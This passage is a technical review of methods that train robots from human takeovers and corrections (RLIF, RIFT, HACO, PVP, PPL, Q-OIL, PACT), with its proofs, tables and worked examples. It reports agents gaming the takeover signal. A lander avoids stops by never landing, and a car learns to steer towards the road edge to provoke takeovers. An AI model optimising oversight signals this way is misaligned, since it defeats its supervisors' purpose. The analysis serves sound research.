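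These tests show that the timing of human takeovers can be informative enough for short tasks. They don't isolate the effect of timing, because the corrections and demonstrations also went into the training data. In the peg test by Iavorskaia and colleagues, the corrections mattered much more than the penalty. The arm's success rate fell to 20% when it no longer copied the human's actions directly, compared with 92% without the penalty. Their arm learned differently from RLIF, but the result is a reason not to credit timing alone for fast learning on a real robot.

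### What the guarantee assumes

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best possible one. Call the difference between a policy's expected return and the best possible return its shortfall. The result is:

shortfall of RLIF ≤ the smaller of (shortfall of the expert, shortfall of the reference policy) + δε / (1 − γ)

The supervisor judges the agent using the reference policy's value function and tends to step in when the value gap exceeds the threshold δ. The quantity ε is how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert or the reference policy, whichever it disagrees with more often. The corresponding limit for DAgger has the same form but includes only the expert's shortfall. RLIF's limit is therefore never higher than DAgger's, and it is lower when the supervisor is better at judging the agent than at driving.

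The proof assumes that the supervisor applies the same threshold in every state. Above that threshold, they take over with a fixed probability of more than one half, and below it, they take over with one minus that probability. Needless takeovers do no harm in this model because they are equally likely for every acceptable action. The proof also assumes that the supervisor finds the behaviour of both the expert and the reference policy acceptable by the same standard, and that the learner finds a policy that maximises the takeover reward.

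The limit quickly becomes useless as the threshold rises. With a discount of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ means multiplying by 100. Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is also 100. If the threshold is 5 and the policies disagree in a fifth of the states, the last term alone is 100, so the result provides no guarantee.

The proof also differs slightly from the algorithm. The proof penalises the action that provokes the takeover, which the drifting robot proposed at step 5, whereas the algorithm penalises the action before it, at step 4. This probably makes little difference for a robot that acts ten times a second, but it could matter more for an agent whose steps are large, such as one that plays a board game.

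A bigger problem is the assumption that the supervisor watches for bad actions everywhere. Many supervisors may watch mainly for danger. They might then let an agent do something useless indefinitely, provided it is safe.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

The highest possible return in RLIF is 0, and a robot that never sets off across the room could earn it, just as it could satisfy the acceptability bound. This is Pronovost and colleagues' main objection to RLIF, and their lunar lander that never landed was an RLIF agent.

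To design the supervisor in that test, the researchers recorded flights by an optimal policy and looked for combinations of speed and position that never occurred. The supervisor stopped the craft only at those combinations, so neither a perfect landing nor staying in the air triggered a stop. The behaviour of the RLIF agents varied considerably between training runs. In another simulation, an RLIF agent controlling a two-legged running robot bounced up and down while moving slowly forward.

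Pronovost and colleagues explain these failures geometrically. For a craft that chooses once between landing, hovering and diving, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1. The possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always makes the same choice. If the supervisor stops only dives, the policies with the fewest stops lie along the edge between landing and hovering. If the supervisor also stops hovering, only the landing corner remains.

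The same reasoning works for long runs. Each policy produces a *visitation distribution*, which gives the share of time that the agent spends in each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over *t* of γ^*t* × the probability of being in state *s* and taking action *a* at step *t*

With a finite number of states and actions, the distributions that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides that may have a great many dimensions. This requires that policies can choose actions at random. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops action *a* in state *s*, the stop rate is

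I(d) = the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions

This formula is linear in *d*, so it reaches its minimum on a *face* of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger. All policies on that face avoid stops equally well.

Pronovost and colleagues measure a supervisor's *informativeness* by the largest difference in true return across this face, and a small difference means an informative supervisor. In the triangle, suppose landing earns 1 and hovering earns 0. The difference is 1 if the supervisor stops only dives, and 0 if they also stop hovering.

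The geometry also explains why the RLIF agents' behaviour varies. The underlying algorithm adds a small bonus for choosing actions at random, which helps an agent explore. When that bonus is very weak compared with the penalty, RLIF chooses the most random behaviour that the supervisor tolerates, which gives the agent no incentive to land rather than hover. If the bonus is too strong, the agent may be stopped more often than it was before training.

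This objection is compatible with Luo and colleagues' good results. Their value-based supervisors evaluated every state by its consequences for the task, and their human operator stepped in whenever the arm seemed to do poorly. An arm that stayed still would presumably have triggered takeovers. The penalty works when the supervisor intervenes for lack of progress as well as for danger.

### Adding what the takeovers leave out

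If takeovers provide too little information about the task, the designer has to supply the rest, most simply by adding a reward for success. Iavorskaia and colleagues give their arm a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure, and they penalize only the first two takeovers in a run. These penalties total at most about 0.2 per run, so the arm gains nothing by avoiding takeovers if this makes it fail. But a person or sensor then has to judge whether each run succeeded, and RLIF was meant to avoid the need for a task reward.

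Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method with which the lander did land, relies instead on the agent's *prior policy*, the one it had before the supervised runs, for example from imitating demonstrations. At each step the agent receives

−(probability of a stop) − ω × (difference between the new policy and the prior policy)

The difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two policies' action probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. In practice, the observed outcome (1 for a stop, 0 for no stop) replaces the probability of a stop. The weight ω is small (0.001 for the lander), so avoiding stops takes priority, and the prior policy mainly affects the choice between behaviours that avoid them about equally well. If the lander's prior policy usually tries to land, this gives it an incentive to keep trying.

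Pronovost and colleagues prove that, with this kind of objective, the best policy is never stopped more often than the prior policy, and is stopped strictly less often unless the prior policy already has the lowest possible stop rate. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent gets better at the task, because that depends on how much information about the task the prior policy contains.

It is natural to record an emergency stop as the end of the run, with no future value, but this can penalize the agent more than intended because it loses all the reward it could have earned later. When Pronovost and colleagues set the stop penalty to zero but still treated stops as endings, the agent learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore includes the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had continued.

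### How RIFT performed

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF on the lander, the running robot and a two-legged walker. Their version of RLIF was RIFT with ω set to zero. The default supervisor stopped the agent when the value of its action fell below that of the optimal action by more than a set threshold. RIFT did better across these tasks, and its advantage was greatest when the threshold was loose and the prior policy was good.

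They also made the lander's supervisor slow or unreliable:

| Supervisor | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 16 steps late | 39% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Would needlessly stop 80% of successful runs | 47% | 92% |
| Would needlessly stop 95% of successful runs | 38% | 85% |
| Would needlessly stop 99% of successful runs | 59% | 61% |

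RLIF's figures are uncertain by around 20 percentage points in most rows, so its apparent recovery between 8 and 16 steps means little. The collapse at 32 steps is much clearer. A late stop puts the penalty on the wrong action, and discounting corrects this only gradually. RIFT was almost unaffected, probably because the prior policy still favoured a sensible landing when the stops carried little information about individual actions.

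Needless stops hurt RIFT more than missed stops did, because a needless stop ends the run and leaves no record of what would have happened next. When the supervisor needlessly stopped 99% of the runs that would have succeeded, RIFT's advantage disappeared.

RIFT also worked when the supervisor objected to the expert's behaviour. In one test, the supervisor stopped descents at speeds that the optimal policy used. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after missing the landing area. RLIF's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the expert's behaviour is acceptable.

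The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to RLIF because emergency stops provide no corrections. The original version of RLIF also stores the human's actions, which might steer the agent towards the task even though they earn no reward of their own. The lander's prior policies also came from imitating an optimal policy, so they contained the kind of knowledge that RIFT requires.

A prior policy without such knowledge doesn't help. If it chooses all actions with equal probability, RIFT is equivalent to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior policy from scratch on the takeover penalty alone. It landed in nearly half of its runs, but it contained no information beyond what the stops had provided. RIFT barely changed the policy's success rate, as they had predicted from their theory.

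They ran no experiments with human supervisors, because it is hard to control exactly when a person steps in. Instead, they used delays of a fixed number of steps and random errors. A tired or distracted person may be late or miss things in particular situations, such as a fast approach to the ground, and those lapses would be harder to average out.

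## Does a takeover show that the human prefers their own action?

RLIF gives the human's action a reward of 0 whether it was good or bad, so the agent learns from the takeover only that something went wrong beforehand. The implied preference also uses the human's action, ranking it above the one the agent was about to take in the same state.

Imitation learning methods such as HG-DAgger train the agent to copy the human's action on the assumption that it is right, and they assume nothing about the agent's action. Learning from the implied preference requires only that the human's action was better than the agent's, so the human's action can be mediocre.

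For the drifting robot, the takeover at step 5 gives one pair:

value of the human's action > value of the robot's action

This ranking is correct because 0.55 is higher than 0.20, even though better steering, worth 0.60, was available. But the pair contains no direct information about steps 1 to 4, including the harmful action at step 4. Constructing the pair also requires a log of the action the robot proposed at step 5 but never carried out.

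The methods below keep collecting pairs for as long as the human is in control. The assumption is weaker for later pairs, because the human decided to reject the robot's behaviour only at the start. A few steps later, the robot might propose a sensible recovery, and the learner would still record it as the worse action.

### HACO: raising one estimate and lowering the other

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car with a method called HACO. The car gets no reward for driving well. Its critic learns a *proxy value*, a score that stands in for the return and comes entirely from the human's takeovers. At every step under human control, training minimises

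Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action)

This lowers the critic's estimate for the replaced action and raises it for the human's.

This loss alone would affect the critic only in states where the human was driving, so HACO also applies the standard critic update, without the reward, to every step. The update moves Q(s, a) towards γQ(s′, a′), plus a bonus for choosing actions at random, which spreads proxy values from the takeover states back to the steps that led there.

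As a side effect of the spreading, a car can get a high score by provoking a takeover, because the proxy values describe driving by the car and the human together. When Li and colleagues trained a car on proxy values without discouraging takeovers, it learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road, which forced the human to take control. In tests without a human, it never reached its destination.

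HACO therefore needs a takeover penalty as well. The penalty applies only to the first step of each takeover and depends on how much the two actions differ:

penalty = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's action

The penalty is 0 when the human's and the agent's actions point in the same direction and 2 when they are opposite. Li and colleagues made it depend on the difference between the actions because people react late. By the time the human takes over, the car may already be steering out of trouble, and a fixed penalty would punish it for that. With a fixed penalty of 1, the car learned to stay at its starting point. Li and colleagues ran this variant only once, but it failed completely.

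The full HACO method worked much better. After 30,000 steps, about 8,300 of them under human control, the car reached its destination in 83% of test drives on roads it had not seen. HG-DAgger had a 4% success rate after 50,000 steps. A standard reinforcement learning method with a hand-written reward reached 82%, but took a million steps and had about 2,770 collisions during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

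HACO's cars drove rather timidly. Human drivers usually slowed the car to get it out of danger, so the critic learned to favour slow driving and frequent yielding. HG-DAgger's small car learned its swerving in much the same way.

### PVP: fixed targets for both actions

HACO's pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap between the two estimates grows, with no natural stopping point. *Proxy value propagation* (PVP), a 2023 method, replaces the growing gap with fixed targets. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the human's action a target of +1 and the replaced action a target of −1:

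(Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

Multiplying this out gives

2 × [Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action)] + Q(s, agent's action)² + Q(s, human's action)² + 2

The first part is twice HACO's loss, and the squares keep the estimates from becoming extreme. In the driving simulator CARLA, cars trained with PVP reached their destination in 73% of tests, compared with 27% without the squares.

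PVP also spreads values to other steps through a critic update that uses no rewards. When Peng and colleagues removed this update, the success rate in the MetaDrive simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

The +1 and −1 don't work as ordinary rewards, because the critic's update requires the state that followed each action. The agent never carried out the action the human replaced, so no state followed it and its −1 can't enter the update. With only the human's +1 left, the agent would earn the most reward by behaving so badly that the human never let go of the controls. In a preliminary experiment with this reward, Peng and colleagues found that the agent learned nothing useful however much the human helped.

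The fixed targets also encode more than a preference. For a step without a takeover, the target is γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If no estimate exceeds 1, this target is at most γ, so the human's action, with a target of +1, has the highest target of all. The drifting robot would learn to rate the human's imperfect steering at +1, and no target would lead it to rate the better steering higher. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume humans always demonstrate the desired action, and that poor human driving harms learning.

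A later version moves further towards imitation by adding a loss that trains the agent to copy the human. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used it in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot within 15 minutes, without any reward or earlier training. The robots learned to move forward without hitting anything and to follow a person at a distance.

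### PPL: copying the pair to states ahead

A careful supervisor takes over before the agent reaches danger, so the agent gets no data from the states where it most needs guidance. *Predictive preference learning* (PPL) uses predictions to make up for the missing data.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), Cai, Peng and Zhou have the agent propose an action and predict where it would be over the next ten steps (one second) if it kept repeating that action. The human sees the predicted path on screen and takes over if it leads to a crash or other unwanted behaviour. The learner then stores the agent's action and the human's action as a pair for the current state, and copies the pair to the first *L* predicted states, where *L* is the *preference horizon*.

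With *L* = 2, the drifting robot would predict two further states on its way to the wall and record in each that the human's steering from step 5 ranks above its own proposal. The robot would learn about states it never entered, but the preference pair would still not cover steps 1 to 4, because PPL extends the pair forwards in time.

PPL has no critic and applies the preference directly to the policy. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, the loss for each pair is

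−log σ(β log π(human's action | s) − β log π(agent's action | s))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Cai and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more likely relative to the agent's. They add a second loss, −log π(human's action | s), which trains the policy to copy the human in the states where the human really acted.

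The copied pairs are guesses. Steering that is right at step 5 may be far too gentle right next to the wall. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned policy's shortfall compared with the human's policy grows no faster than

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how much the copied pairs differ from pairs made by sampling the human's and the agent's actions afresh in each state, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent actually visits. A longer horizon makes δ_dist smaller and δ_pref larger. In the driving test, the best horizon was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

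Human drivers then supervised several methods for 10,000 steps each:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

PPL also did better than PVP in two simulated robot-arm tasks, which used a trained policy in place of a human. PPL wiped a board clean in 80% of tests, compared with 58% for PVP, and fitted a metal ring over a peg in 51%, compared with 35%. The trained policy succeeded in only 60% of tests on the ring task.

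The most informative results come from variants of PPL that Cai and colleagues trained with a simulated expert driver:

| Variant | Success in tests |
|---|---|
| Full PPL | 81% |
| Random action in place of the human's | 45% |
| Copying the human's real actions, no pairs | 42% |
| Random action in place of the agent's | 38% |
| Imitating the human's action in the predicted states, no comparison | 36% |
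| Pairs alone, without copying the human's real actions | 4% |

The fifth row helps to distinguish a preference from a demonstration. In this variant, the agent is trained to copy the human's action in the same predicted states that full PPL uses. Success was slightly lower than without the predicted states and less than half that of full PPL. An action the human took half a second earlier is probably not the right one in the predicted state, but it can still be better than continuing towards a crash.

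The last row shows the risk of relying on preferences alone. The preference loss depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so a policy can reduce it by making the agent's old action extremely unlikely without making the human's action likely. The copying loss prevents this.

These success rates vary widely between experiments. HACO reached 83% in its original MetaDrive test, 14% when Peng and colleagues ran it there for 40,000 steps with keyboard control, and 11% in Cai and colleagues' shorter test. Some of the same researchers worked on all three papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the differences. The way people take over may explain some of them. In the original HACO experiments, success fell from 83% to 40% in a run where the human took over less often and for longer.

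### OHP-RL: weakening an outdated preference

A pair stays in the training data while the agent improves. Even after the drifting robot learns to steer better than the human did at step 5, the old pair still pulls it towards the human's steering.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, deal with this by giving each preference a weight that depends on the state. Their robot arm receives a reward of 1 for completing its task, so its critic estimates task success and learns only from actions that the arm or the human carried out. The policy also has a preference loss:

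gate(s) × (distance from the policy's action to the human's action − distance from the policy's action to the rejected action)

In takeover states, the gate trains towards

σ(Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, an action from the current policy))

The training target is 0 in states where the arm was acting on its own. The comparison with the human's action uses a new action from the current policy, because the rejected action may no longer resemble what the arm would do. When the critic rates the new action above the human's, the target for this comparison falls below 0.5.

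In the wall example, though, the target would fall only slightly. With the true values in place of the critic's estimates, it starts at σ(0.55 − 0.20), or about 0.59, and falls to σ(0.55 − 0.60), or about 0.49, once the robot has learned the best steering. The outdated preference would lose about a sixth of its weight, and the task reward would have to overcome the rest.

The experiments are consistent with a modest benefit from this part of the design. When Mo and colleagues trained the arm to press a bell, a gate with a constant target of 0.5 in takeover states also reached 100% success, but the arm took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. A single fixed weight for all preferences reached 76%. Preferences without reinforcement learning from the task reward reached only 34%, which again suggests that preference pairs need support from another source.

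OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of trials at pushing a ball, compared with 46% for the next-best method. Its lead was much smaller at moving a sandbag, where it succeeded in 68% of trials and the next best in 66%. HACO, which ignores the task reward, succeeded in at most 6% of trials on any of the three tasks. A modified version of PVP matched OHP-RL on the bell task but reached only 32% and 34% on the other two.

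Mo and colleagues also tested crude corrections. In the sandbag task, the operator normally moved the arm to a state near the desired path. In the second version, the operator only moved the arm away from the unsafe area in every correction. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%. The success rate of SILRI, a competing method that pulls the policy towards an imitation of the corrections, fell from 66% to 30%.

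This is good evidence for treating corrections as preferences when the human is only getting the robot out of trouble. Moving away from danger is better than what the robot was about to do, but copying that movement does not teach the robot to carry a sandbag.

### Preferences among the states before the takeover

The methods so far compare actions from the takeover onwards, and either ignore the earlier steps or let the critic spread values back to them. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the earlier states with each other, using assumptions about how the human's opinion of the robot changes before a takeover.

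Their *steadily falling* hypothesis is that each state before the takeover is worse than the one before it, based on the idea that people monitor behaviour continuously and step in when deviations have built up. Their *peak-then-drop* hypothesis is that the robot may do well at first, with each state better than the last until some peak and worse than the last from then on. The time of the peak is unknown, so the training procedure alternates between estimating it and refitting the value function.

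For the drifting robot, the two hypotheses produce these pairs, if the estimated peak is at step 2:

| States compared | True values | Steadily falling | Peak then drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1 is better | 2 is better |
| 2 and 3 | 0.95 and 0.93 | 2 is better | 2 is better |
| 3 and 4 | 0.93 and 0.85 | 3 is better | 3 is better |
| 4 and 5 | 0.85 and 0.60 | 4 is better | 4 is better |

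Both hypotheses order the last three pairs correctly but rank one of the first two states above the other, although the two are equally good. The last pair reflects the damage from the robot's action at step 4, which the comparison of actions at step 5 did not reflect. But a pair contains only an order, so the learner cannot infer from these labels that the fall from 0.85 to 0.60 was much larger than the fall from 0.95 to 0.93.

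The steadily falling hypothesis suits this example because each value is the undiscounted chance of finishing with the best possible driving. That chance can't rise on average, since no action is better than the best one. With discounting, a state's value rises as the robot approaches its goal, so the peak-then-drop hypothesis becomes more natural. A robot that makes good progress for most of its run and then goes wrong would get many false labels under the steadily falling hypothesis.

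Wang and Fitzgerald tested both hypotheses on 876 corrections from an existing study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They also built preferences from the corrections. One version compared the average value of the human's whole path with that of the robot's remaining plan. Another matched 30 points on the two paths and compared each pair.

The learner fitted a value function to the pairs by maximising the probability of each preference:

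probability that *x* ranks above *y* = Φ((V(x) − V(y)) / 0.1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger difference in value makes the preference more certain. The inputs to V described the robot's movement relative to a possible goal, such as its distance from the goal and how directly it moved.

Nobody can observe the human's true values, so Wang and Fitzgerald used two indirect tests. In *goal inference*, they used the learned values to infer which location in a grid the object should go to. In *correction forecasting*, a second network used the recent history of values to predict the time left until the takeover. The table shows average errors from the runs they used to choose the settings. The goal error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and lower is better in both columns.

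| Source of the preferences | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Correction, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before the takeover, steadily falling | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before the takeover, peak then drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The correction was most useful for working out the goal when the learner compared the paths point by point. The states before the takeover were most useful for predicting when the takeover would happen. The simpler hypothesis did better on both tests. Comparing only consecutive states also worked better than comparing every earlier state with every later one.

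Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the best source of each kind by learning two separate value functions. The combination had the lowest goal error and the second-lowest forecasting error, but it was not significantly better than the best single source on either test. It was significantly better on both tests than a method adapted from Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of supervisors.

Shuffling the values in each history tested whether the forecasts used the pattern of values over time. Forecasts became significantly worse for five of the six models. The exception was the model trained on point-by-point comparisons, which had never learned from the period before a takeover.

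They also tested the models on people whose corrections were not in the training data. The combined model did about as well on these people as on familiar ones, which suggests that it had learned something common to many supervisors. For the new people, the point-by-point model forecast takeovers less accurately, and the method adapted from Korkmaz and Bıyık was worse at inferring goals.

These tests don't establish that the human's opinion fell in the way the labels assume. The learner was given the true goal, and training adjusted the value function so that the assumed order fitted best at that goal. Every run in the data also contained a takeover, so the forecaster only had to predict when it would happen, not whether it would. A model could do well on this test and still raise constant false alarms in runs that need no help.

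Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot policy with the learned values, so it is unknown whether preferences among earlier states would make a robot behave better or need fewer takeovers.

### How often is the human's action better?

Every pair that uses a correction relies on the assumption that the human's behaviour was better than the robot's. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' logs, the human's action had the higher estimated value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so about 30% to 48% of the pairs would have been the wrong way round or tied.

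Other measurements from the study support the same conclusion. Teegavarapu and colleagues converted action values into the number of steps needed to finish the task. On average, finishing took 3.16 times as many steps after a human action during a correction as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as many for ordinary demonstrations. If the best action would finish the task in 20 steps, these ratios correspond to about 63 and 38 steps. Over their full length, 83% of corrections made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the arm further from finishing.

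The figure of 51.8% to 69.9% is a problem for imitation as well as for preferences. Imitation assumes that the human's action is the best one available, which is false whenever the robot's action was better. Treating corrections as preferences removes the errors that arise when the human's action is better than the robot's but not the best, as at step 5 of the wall example. It doesn't remove the errors that arise when the human's action is worse than the robot's.

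A wrong preference can do more damage than a wrong demonstration. An imitation learner copies the poor action, whereas PVP also gives the robot's better action a target of −1. Repeated takeovers can average out some of these errors. Suppose many takeovers in the same state involve the same two actions, and the human chooses the better one 51.8% of the time. With PVP's pairwise loss alone, the critic's estimates would settle at +0.036 for the better action and −0.036 for the other. This order is correct, but the difference is so small that other errors in the critic could easily reverse it. At 69.9%, the estimates would be about +0.4 and −0.4, and a reversal would be much less likely.

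Some of the disagreement may reflect different ways of doing the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's final policy often preferred actions that differed from the human's and had higher estimated values, even though both usually succeeded. A person might grasp an object from the left while the robot has learned to grasp it from the right. Even if the person really prefers the left grasp, training on this pair of actions would teach the robot to avoid a grasp that works.

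The figure is also a limited test of what people prefer. It comes from eight people using a simplified control device, and the critic's estimates contain errors. More importantly, each action value assumes that the reference policy chooses every later action, whereas the human was choosing between driving for a while and leaving the robot in control.

At step 5, for example, the robot's action is worth 0.20 if an excellent driver takes over right afterwards, but if the robot keeps steering towards the wall, its chance of finishing undamaged may be close to 0. The human could be right to take over even if their first movement is no better than the robot's. Wang and Fitzgerald's comparison of whole paths is closer to the human's choice than a comparison of single actions, but it was the least accurate of their four sources for inferring the goal.

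## Can a successful rescue make the agent's mistake look good?

Many systems, unlike RLIF, reward the agent for finishing the task. When a human takes over and finishes it, the agent may receive that reward. The critic can then pass the reward back through the correction to the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

### One rescued run

Suppose the human steers the drifting robot away from the wall at step 5, keeps driving, and earns a reward of 1 when the robot gets across the room undamaged at step 7. The table shows the return from each step with a discount of 0.9, first without a takeover penalty and then with a penalty of −1 at step 4.

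| Step | In control | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | 0.53 | −0.20 |
| 2 | robot | 0.59 | −0.22 |
| 3 | robot | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| 4 | robot | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| 5 | human | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 | human | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 | human | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the robot's most harmful action gets the highest return of its four actions because it was closest in time to the success. It can also be rated above the best action in the same state. The best action at step 4 leads to an undamaged finish 85% of the time. If successful runs always end at step 7, its average return is 0.85 × 0.729, or about 0.62. A critic fitted to this one rescue would rate the mistake higher, at 0.73. With the penalty, the mistake gets −0.27 and correctly ranks below the best action.

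The figure of 0.73 is too high partly because the rescue was lucky. The human's steering at step 5 gives at most a 55% chance of finishing undamaged, so over many rescued runs the mistake's average return would fall to about 0.40. The rest of the error comes from the human's help. The robot's own proposal at step 5 gives at most a 20% chance of finishing undamaged, so over many unaided runs the average would be 0.15 or less. Correcting this part of the error requires unaided runs, which a careful supervisor prevents.

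The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the success. *ROVE* uses −500, the same as for a failed run, while an ordinary step gets a reward of −1. The robot's steps before a rescue therefore get about the same return as steps that led to failure.

### With a rescuer or without one

A critic can estimate how good an action is if a rescuer is present, or how good it is if the agent has to continue alone. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define both versions. They differ only in the next action that the critic's target uses:

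- **Empirical policy value:** r + γQ(s′, the action that was carried out)
- **Virtual policy value:** r + γQ(s′, the action the agent would choose)

For the mistake at step 4, the empirical version uses the human's steering at step 5, and the virtual version uses the robot's own proposal.

An agent that will work alone after training needs the virtual version. If a supervisor will still be there, the empirical version predicts how well the two will do together. But an agent trained on it has little reason to avoid needing help, as with the HACO car, which learned to provoke takeovers. The same distinction applies to measuring success. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) counts a run with a takeover as assisted even if the robot finishes it alone.

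Some successful systems still use values that include the effect of the rescuer's actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π\*0.6*, 2025) fit their value function to the returns of all recorded runs, including those with human corrections. They accept that this is less optimal than a critic that evaluates the current policy, but found it simple and highly reliable. Robots trained this way made espresso for 13 hours straight.

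*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) also fits a critic to recorded returns, without any label for who was in control. The agent then copies either the recorded action or its own current choice, whichever the critic rates higher. After the lucky rescue, the agent could copy the robot's mistake at step 4.

Wang and Wang's robot learned to plug in a USB connector with 99% success in 30 minutes, while an established method, HIL-SERL, took about five hours. The credit that mistakes get from rescues evidently did not prevent fast learning on this task. Perhaps it matters less as the robot improves and unaided runs make up more of the data. Wang and Wang list a comparison between their critic and the standard kind as future work, so the result doesn't show that fitting recorded returns caused the speedup.

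*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, which rewards only task success and uses the virtual version, so in principle it estimates what the robot can do alone. But the robot never carried out its proposal at step 5, so the critic has to estimate that action's value from similar recorded actions, which may include the human's successful steering. If the estimate is 0.80, the target for the mistake at step 4 is 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72. The paper warns operators against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because this leads to overestimated values, especially early in training.

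A high value for the mistake can be right, though. Once the robot has learned to make the same recovery itself, the drift at step 4 is less harmful.

Ending the record at the takeover would also keep the agent's mistake from getting credit for the human's success, but it would penalise the agent too heavily, as it did with emergency stops. Pronovost and colleagues address that problem for emergency stops by including the estimated value of the next state. This avoids using the human's success directly, but the estimate can still be too high for the same reason as in HIL-SERL.

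### Q-OIL: keeping a bonus away from the mistake

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives a bonus *b* for every step under human control, on the idea that even a clumsy correction usually shows the robot a part of the task worth exploring. With a single critic, this would make the leak worse. In the rescued run, the three human steps add *b* + 0.9*b* + 0.81*b* to the return at step 5, which is discounted to 2.44*b* at step 4. With a bonus of 0.5, the mistake would gain 1.22 from the bonuses, more than it gains from the success.

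Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. Their targets are:

- **Task critic:** r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
- **Optimistic critic:** r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the task reward, *a′* is an action from the current policy, and *b* is zero for the robot's own steps. Both targets use the task critic's next-state estimate, which contains no bonus. The policy learns from the optimistic critic and from a small loss that trains it to copy the human's actions.

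Suppose the robot has learned to choose the human's actions from step 5 onwards. The optimistic critic's target is then 0.81 + *b* at step 5 and 0.73 at step 4. The bonus reaches back only as far as the correction, but the success reward still reaches the mistake. Using two critics therefore solves the problem that the bonus created, but not the original one.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared using two critics with using one in three simulated robot-arm tasks with a simulated supervisor. They varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. The success rate was stable across this range with two critics, but with one it fell as the bonus grew, and learning failed at the highest values.

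A simpler test shows why. An agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with help from an imperfect expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose clearly towards the goal and the agent reached it.

The separation is less strict when the critic is a neural network because, as Teegavarapu and colleagues note, the network also spreads the bonus to similar steps. The robot's last steps before a takeover happen in states very similar to the human's, although its actions usually differ.

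The bonus does not need to be phased out on a schedule. As the robot improves and takeovers become rarer, human steps make up less of the training data, so the bonus has less influence.

On a real arm, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The comparison method was the same except that it had no bonus:

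| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Human-controlled steps with Q-OIL | Human-controlled steps without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 50% | 0% | 18% | 25% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 11% | 24% |

The differences are large, but the pouring results come from only ten test runs per method. The pouring results support the bonus, while the evidence for separating the critics comes from the simulated tests.

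### PACT: lowering the value of suspect steps

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, directly address the leak of the success reward back to the robot's mistake. Their method, PACT, extends HIL-SERL by finding the part of a rescued run where the robot went wrong and lowering the critic's targets there.

To find that part, PACT trains a progress model on 20 successful demonstrations. The model uses camera images and the arm's position to predict how much of the task is complete. A suspect segment begins when predicted progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The segment ends when predicted progress starts to rise steadily again, or just before the takeover if it never does.

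The size of the reduction depends on how the critic rates the two actions at the takeover:

correction = max(0, Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, human's action))

The target for each step in the suspect segment becomes

r + γQ(s′, a′) − w × correction

The weight *w* rises from about 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end, because the last steps are more likely to have caused the takeover.

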